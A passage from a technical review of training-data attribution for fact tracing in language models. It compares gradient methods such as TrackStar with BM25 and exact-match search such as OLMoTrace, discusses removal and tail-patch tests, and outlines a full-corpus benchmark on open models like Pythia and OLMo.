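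The output layer is also where matching answers count most, so this shortcut could work poorly for fact tracing. Ran and colleagues gave a small demonstration using a sentence about a cat sleeping on a blanket as the query. Comparing prediction errors token by token ranked two advertisements for cat and blanket products above the paraphrase "Feline dozing on coverlet". A second score, which compares the errors through the model's word vectors, ranked the paraphrase above both advertisements. Their main tests cover planted backdoors, telling finance from medical text, and selecting good training data, so they don't measure how well the method traces facts.

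### Open models with public training data

The TrackStar paper announces the release of its prompts, the model's outputs and a web viewer for the retrieved passages, but doesn't mention releasing the model. Other researchers can therefore check the retrievals but can't run a new gradient method on the same weights. To test one, they need a model whose weights and training data are both public.

Pythia and OLMo are the obvious choices of model family. EleutherAI, a research group, trained all the Pythia models on a public corpus called the Pile. The Allen Institute for AI trained the first versions of OLMo on *Dolma* (2024), a public corpus of three trillion tokens. The release described in *Olmo 3* (2025) includes the data and checkpoints for every stage of training, and the paper lists Marin and Apertus as other fully open models.

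The storage and computation needed for a full search depend heavily on the model family. OLMo 2 trained on 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, 29 times as many tokens as C4. An index of that corpus in TrackStar's format would take up about 830 terabytes. Pythia trained on about 300 billion tokens, a little over a tenth as many as the first 1-billion-parameter OLMo, so a full search would need about twice as much gradient computation as the C4 experiment.

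Several studies have already counted triples in these corpora, which is the first step of a tracing benchmark. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) describes counts made by rebuilding the batches on which OLMo trained, in their original order. This shows how often the model had seen a pair of names by any given step, which is not possible with a shuffled corpus. With similar counts, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that OLMo recalls it, after about 1.7 trillion tokens. (A correlation this high almost certainly compares groups of facts, since a single answer is simply right or wrong.)

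Counting the documents that name both entities may not be enough. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) compares counts in Olmo 3's training data with how well a simple linear map reproduces each relation inside the model. The rank correlation was 0.57 for documents naming the object, 0.46 for documents naming both entities, and 0.14 for documents naming the subject. The p-values aren't adjusted for the ten measures tried, so their order is tentative. Still, single-entity counts take little extra work and could help explain why gradient methods retrieve so many passages that share only the answer.

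None of these studies scored a tracing method. They show that the facts and the documents are available, but someone still has to run the search and judge the results.

### Exact-match search

Searching trillions of tokens for a string of words takes much less computation than comparing gradients. The search engine Infini-gram uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it. All occurrences of "Carleton College" are therefore next to each other in the list, and a binary search finds them in about 40 steps, because $2^{40}$ is about a trillion.

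Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used infini-gram to link the answers of OLMo models to their complete training data. Their system works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the stretches made up of the rarest words, one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
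4. It merges overlapping stretches and snippets from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's question and the model's answer as the query.

The index needs 40 terabytes of disk and no GPU. Each answer token requires about 960 disk reads, and the disks perform 80,000 reads per second, so a 458-token answer should take about 5.5 seconds. The measured average for answers of that length was 4.46 seconds.

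Liu and colleagues give an example of how this can help with a fact. OLMo generated the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the system found documents containing those words. But their evaluation doesn't measure whether a document supports a fact. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the documents retrieved for 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3, and the first document for each conversation averaged 1.82. A document on the right topic can score 3 without containing the claim. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

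Word-for-word matching would also do poorly on the queries of a fact-tracing benchmark. The Carleton query contains the phrase "is located in the following country", which few web pages use. The longest useful match would often be "Carleton College" alone, and the search would return up to ten random pages containing that name. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar weakness on program code. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but after variables were renamed, its MRR on snippets longer than 15 tokens was 30 to 45 points below that of a competing method. Each new name broke a long match into short ones that many files share.

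Exact search is more useful for building the benchmark than for tracing. It can list every document that contains a known name for each entity in a fact. If only five documents match, a person can read them all and produce a nearly complete set of labels, which makes recall measurable. The search would still miss documents that refer to an entity only by a pronoun or an unlisted name. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a version of the engine for corpora of up to a petabyte, with an index 7% the size of a suffix array and a public web interface, so even a small group could make such lists.

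### Attribution libraries

Running a gradient method over a corpus used to mean writing most of the software. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, present an open library that includes the first open implementation of TrackStar. The documentation page, Bergson's *Trackstar*, describes a single command that estimates $R$ from the training data and the queries, mixes the two, and scores the training data. By default it shrinks 1,000 directions, as in the original. (The page credits the method to "Bae et al."; the paper it links to is by Chang and colleagues.)

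The library can either store the gradients of the corpus for later searches or score each example and discard its gradient. The second option is usually better for a benchmark because the queries are fixed and only their gradients need to stay in memory. In TrackStar's format, the gradients of 5,415 queries take up 1.4 gigabytes, compared with 96 terabytes for the C4 index. But every new query requires another pass over the corpus. Quirke and colleagues add that this mode needs no compression, but skipping compression works only for a few queries at a time, since 5,415 uncompressed gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model would fill 87 terabytes.

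The researchers checked the methods by retraining GPT-2, a small model, 400 times on different parts of a Wikipedia-based dataset and correlating the predicted effects with the real ones. The rank correlation was 0.18 for TrackStar, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.98 for MAGIC, which works backwards through the whole training run. TrackStar scales best but was the least accurate, though the researchers had compressed its gradients to 1,024 numbers per module. MAGIC requires rerunning the training with its own bookkeeping, which rules it out for a finished pretraining run of this size.

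The library also comes with a set of invented facts and a command that reports MRR and recall@k, but the paper gives no scores on them. The table shows how each study mentioned here tested its method:

| Study | Largest corpus searched | Check of the results | Scores on triples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, TrackStar | 365 million passages | Entailment judge | Yes |
| Jiao and colleagues, DATE-LM | 5,000 unrelated examples plus the labelled ones | FTRACE labels | Yes |
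| Liu and colleagues, OLMoTrace | 3.2 billion documents | Relevance to 98 conversations | No, one fact as an example |
| *Infini-gram mini* | Tens of terabytes of web text | Speed, and a search for leaked test questions | No |
| Quirke and colleagues, Bergson | A fine-tuning set | Retraining | No |
| Li and colleagues, LoRIF | 3.8 million examples | Retraining, and the effect of one training step | No |
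| Ran and colleagues, output layer only | Small task-specific sets | Backdoors, topics, data quality | No |

Jiao and colleagues used an open model, Pythia, but searched only a small pool of examples. On their 285 facts, BM25 ranked 78% of the supporting examples in the top 50, compared with 23% for the best gradient method. No study in the table both searched the complete corpus of an open model and scored the results on triples.

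### A full-corpus test on an open model

The pieces for such a test exist. Pythia is the cheaper place to start, and the same steps apply to OLMo:

1. Choose the facts. The 5,415 published queries are a good source, but their frequencies come from C4, so they need new counts in the model's own corpus. Reading the commonest ones by hand will catch queries such as the one about "City". A sample of 100 facts from each of six frequency groups would give a hit rate with a standard error of at most 0.05 per group and 0.02 overall. This is enough to see a gap like the one between BM25 and TrackStar, but not the 0.02 between BM25 and Gecko.

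2. Test the model on every query and record its answers, including the wrong ones. Keep the facts it gets wrong, but report them separately.

3. Search the whole corpus with methods that work differently, for instance BM25, a text-embedding model, normalised gradients and TrackStar. All of them should search the same passages, split in the same way. For OLMo, this includes the data from later training stages, where a fact may appear again.

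4. Merge duplicates before taking the top ten. Liu and colleagues note that many documents occur more than ten times in the pretraining data, so copies of one page could otherwise fill a method's whole list.

5. Judge the union of the results. With four methods and 600 queries, there are at most 24,000 passages, and fewer where the lists overlap. The judge shouldn't know which method found a passage. For rare facts, add every document that exact search finds for the two names.

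6. Have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each method, both acceptances and rejections, and correct the scores for the errors.

7. Report the MRR, the hit rate and the share of supporting passages in the top ten for each method and frequency group. The union also allows a relative recall. If the methods together found 12 supporting passages for the Carleton query and BM25 found eight of them, its relative recall is 0.67. Its real recall is probably lower, because there may be passages that no method found.

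8. Publish the passages and the judgements. Someone with a new method then has to judge only the passages that are not yet in the union, though relative recall has to be recalculated for all the methods whenever the union grows.

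## Testing whether the labelled sentences are the ones that taught the model

An alignment label marks a sentence as stating a fact, but it doesn't show that the model learned the fact from that sentence. Researchers can test this by training the model again without the labelled examples and checking whether it still answers correctly. They can also train the finished model for one more step on a labelled example and measure how much the probability of the right answer changes.

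### Removing examples from fine-tuning

*TRAK* reports a removal test on the real facts in FTRACE. Its researchers fine-tuned mT5-small on all 1.56 million masked examples and picked 50 facts that the model answered correctly only afterwards. They then made three smaller training sets, each missing different examples, and fine-tuned fresh copies of the pretrained model on them. The results are averages over eight models:

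| Examples removed | Number removed | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled proponents | 10,780 | 12 points |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10 points |
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34 points |

Without the labelled examples, the models still answered about 88% of the questions correctly. If they had learned these facts from those examples, accuracy should have fallen close to zero.

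The different sizes of the three removals don't explain TRAK's lead, because BM25 removed slightly more examples than TRAK and had less than a third of the effect. Random variation between training runs is a bigger concern. The drops are relative to the original model, which answered all 50 facts correctly because the researchers chose only facts it got right. A model retrained on the full data might miss some of them. If it missed five, for example, retraining without removing anything would produce a 10-point drop, and the drops of 10 and 12 points could be mostly noise. TRAK's 34-point drop would still be far larger.

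*TRAK* suggests several reasons why the labelled examples mattered so little. Some labels may be wrong. A model may also work out which country the largest pyramid is in by combining a sentence that places it in Giza with one that places Giza in Egypt, though neither is labelled for that question. Or it may learn from a sentence about Bulgarians the pattern that makes someone from Korea "Korean". mT5's pretraining data also included Wikipedia, and removing a sentence from the fine-tuning data doesn't undo that.

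A large drop in accuracy also doesn't show that TRAK found the sources of particular facts. Its lists may include many examples that teach the model which answers are common, and *TRAK* doesn't report accuracy on facts outside the chosen 50. If accuracy on those facts fell too, removing the examples had damaged the model more generally.

### Removing documents from pretraining

Nobody seems to have retrained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch without the sources of a set of facts. Chang and colleagues considered such tests intractable at full scale, but removing the sources of all the test facts at once would need only one extra training run per tracing method, rather than one per passage. Kandpal and colleagues did something similar with a 4.8-billion-parameter model, but they removed about 30% of the corpus, which can change the model in other ways.

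In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed by repeating only a short stretch of training. Using OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they looked for facts that a model first answered correctly at a particular checkpoint and continued to answer correctly later. They then went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced some of the documents that followed it, and trained to the same point again, which took 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one.

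Replacing every document that named both the subject and the object lowered accuracy on these facts, but accuracy was still 31 to 67 points higher than always giving a relation's most common answer would achieve. Replacing every document that named either entity stopped the model from learning the facts at all, though this changed 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case, so the effect was specific to the chosen facts.

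The documents that name both entities include nearly everything that distant supervision would label, yet the model learned most of these facts without them. The experiment did not change earlier batches, where the model may have seen suitable documents, so the result applies only to one short stretch early in training.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removed facts from a whole corpus instead. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on 60 billion tokens of Persian. They then tested 500 facts in Persian by having the model choose among five plausible answers:

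| Persian training data | Share of text removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that name both entities | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without sentences that name the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Without random other sentences | 7.8% | 47.2% |

A model with no Persian training scored 26.0%. Removing the training sentences that name both the subject and the object, from which a sentence-level alignment draws its labels, lowered the trained model's score by 6.6 points. Removing every mention of the subject lowered it by 14.2 points. Oji and colleagues think the model may connect a subject and an object that appear in different sentences of the same document, which no sentence-level label can capture. The model could also carry some facts over from English, so neither removal eliminates everything it could have learned from.

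### One more training step

The tail-patch score of Chang and colleagues avoids retraining. It starts from the finished model with weights $\theta$ and takes a single training step on one retrieved example, with the settings used in pretraining. If $\theta_i$ are the weights after a step on the $i$-th example and $p(q,\theta)$ is the probability of the right answer, the score for a query is

$$\text{tail-patch}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[p(q,\theta_i)-p(q,\theta)\big]$$

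Each step starts again from $\theta$, so the examples don't build on one another. The main results use $k=10$. The table gives the gains in percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the two columns in the middle split the top-ten results by whether the model already answered the query correctly:

| Source of the examples | T-REx, top 1 | T-REx, top 10 | Model right | Model wrong | C4, top 10 |
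|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled sentences | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 1.10 | no labels |
| BM25 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 1.90 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 1.42 | 2.11 |

TrackStar, the gradient method, leads in every column. Its top sentence affects the model about twice as much as a labelled sentence does, although BM25 and Gecko are much better at finding labelled sentences. TrackStar also leads with two other sets of query templates. The order of the rest is less stable; for example, BM25 scored 0.57 and the labelled sentences 0.55 with one of those sets.

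Part of TrackStar's lead comes from the design of the test, which favours gradient methods much as labels from string matching may favour BM25. A gradient method ranks examples by the estimated effect of one training step, and the tail-patch score measures the actual effect of one step. TrackStar also chooses the best of 19.6 million sentences, while a fact has only 2.5 labelled ones on average, and no one selected those for their effect.

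The estimate isn't perfect, though. The plain gradient dot product scored 0.35 on T-REx, compared with 0.65 after normalisation, and 0.04 on C4, compared with 1.95 (with rescaled gradients). In theory it should do best, since it directly approximates the effect of a step. Chang and colleagues call the result somewhat surprising and conclude that normalisation removes noise. The optimiser may also contribute, because Adafactor limits the size of each update, so a passage with a huge gradient doesn't produce an equally huge step.

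### What one step leaves out

A training step from the final checkpoint shows what the model would learn from an example now, which may differ from what it learned during training. On T-REx, the model may never have trained on the sentence. On C4, it did train on the passage, but earlier in a run of 187,000 steps and in batches with many other passages. In the tail-patch test, a single example determines the whole update. The learning rate is also less than a quarter of its peak at the end of training, under the usual form of the schedule that Chang and colleagues used.

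Saturation makes the score especially unreliable for facts that the model knows well. Suppose a step raises the log-odds of the answer by 0.05. The probability rises by about 1.25 percentage points if it started at 50%, but by only 0.05 if it started at 99%, so the same sentence looks 25 times less influential in the second case. This probably explains much of the gap between the columns for right and wrong answers. A sentence that taught the model a fact may also score almost nothing because the model learned the fact so well.

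Reporting the change in log-odds as well as in probability would reduce this problem, but researchers already use several versions of the score. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes one that takes a single step on all $k$ examples together and records the change in log probability. Its figures can't be compared with those in the table.

The evidence on whether one training step predicts the effect of removal is mixed. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports removing the retrieved examples and retraining the model, and concludes that the tail-patch score is a meaningful substitute for this test. But *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* finds in its experiments that different definitions of influence can give nearly unrelated results, so a check on one model and task may not carry over to another.

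### Agreement with the labels grows with scale

Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's MRR rose with model size, from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and with the amount of text the model had trained on. They infer that more capable models rely more on passages that state a fact and less on associations, such as between a name and a nationality. If so, labels that mark passages stating a fact would better identify the passages that influenced larger models.

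Accuracy also rose with model size, with the three models answering 16.3%, 28.0% and 32.4% of the full set of facts correctly. This increase is unlikely to explain the trend, since TrackStar's MRR is slightly higher for facts that the 8-billion-parameter model gets wrong.

A more serious objection is that the MRR compares the labels with TrackStar's estimate of influence, which may improve with scale. A larger model may represent meaning better, so its gradients for two statements of the same fact may be more alike even if it depends on those statements no more than a small model does. Comparing the tail-patch scores of labelled sentences and TrackStar's sentences at each model size would help separate these explanations, but Chang and colleagues give the scores for labelled sentences only for the largest model. In that model, the labelled sentences have just over half the effect of TrackStar's,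 so agreement is far from complete. The trend has also been measured only up to a model trained on about 320 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the 4.6 trillion used to train OLMo 2.

### What a tracing method should be scored on

Someone checking a model's claim needs a document that states it. TrackStar's top passage for the origin of the Munich Symphony Orchestra is about an orchestra in Amsterdam, so it is useless to that person, however much it influences the model. Labels that mark which passages state a fact are therefore the right target for a tool that shows users a source. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a practical version of this approach. Its system retrieves training text with representations similar to the output's, because estimating the effect of removing examples is intractable at that scale. The paper calls the result a proxy for influence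 and doesn't claim it is a causal account.

This position makes the model almost irrelevant. *TRAK* points out that ordinary text retrieval or a web search can find support for a claim, whereas finding what caused a model to make the claim requires a method that depends on the model. If BM25 is best at finding sources, that may just be because the task is search. There are still reasons to search the training data in particular, such as checking whether it supports a claim, but none of them requires computing gradients.

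On the other view, a method should be judged by how well it predicts the effects of changing the training data. *TRAK* proposes the linear datamodeling score for this. Researchers train models on many random subsets $S_j$ of the data. For each subset, they add up the method's scores $\tau(z,q)$ for the examples it contains, and compare the sums with the models' actual outputs $f(q,S_j)$, such as the log-odds of the answer:

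$$\text{LDS}(q)=\rho\Big(\big\{f(q,S_j)\big\}_j,\ \Big\{\sum_{z\in S_j}\tau(z,q)\Big\}_j\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation. A reliable estimate requires 100 to 500 models, which rules out large pretraining runs. The score also works poorly for common facts. If a fact appears in 100 documents, a random half of the data will usually contain 40 to 60 of them, so the model's answer may barely vary between subsets.

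Two papers from 2026 take this view further. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* argues that retrieval and entailment metrics are unsuitable because attribution seeks causal influence rather than overlap between texts. But that argument concerns open-ended writing, where no single passage is the right answer, whereas a fact from a knowledge base does have passages that state it. Li and colleagues found a similar split outside fact tracing in their work on LoRIF. Examples chosen by similar representations got higher relevance ratings from a language-model judge than those chosen by an earlier gradient method, but had a much lower tail-patch score.

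In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) propose judging attribution by whether it improves decisions about training data. Researchers would use attribution to find properties that make text useful, turn these into rules for selecting data, and test the rules on a new corpus. The rules would have to beat less compute-intensive selection methods at the same total compute, including the compute used to find the rules. The paper reports no experiments, but the authors say their position would be refuted if rules derived from attribution failed to beat simple classifiers or filters based on how predictable a text is.

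They mainly argue that data's past influence differs from its future usefulness. Data that helped a model learn something may add little once the model has learned it, and the final checkpoint no longer shows the path that training took. They also warn that removing a document, giving it more weight and replacing part of the training mixture are different interventions, so evidence about the effect of one doesn't establish the effects of the others. For example, they describe work by Coalson and colleagues (2025) in which removing the 10% of documents that a gradient method ranked as most responsible for toxic output cut toxicity by at most 10%. Acting on about 2% of the tokens during training instead cut it by a factor of four to ten.

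This is a good test of whether attribution is worth its cost to a model developer, but it can't replace a fact-tracing benchmark. A method could produce excellent rules for selecting data without ever finding the source of a particular fact, and Matlin and colleagues explicitly exclude attribution that looks for supporting sources.

To correct a false claim, a developer needs labels to identify the pages that are wrong and a removal test to find out whether deleting them is enough. Suppose a model gives the wrong birthplace for someone. BM25 can find the pages that state the error, and the developer can delete them. But if the model also guesses the city from the person's name, it may repeat the error after retraining, much as mT5 kept most of its answers without the labelled sentences.
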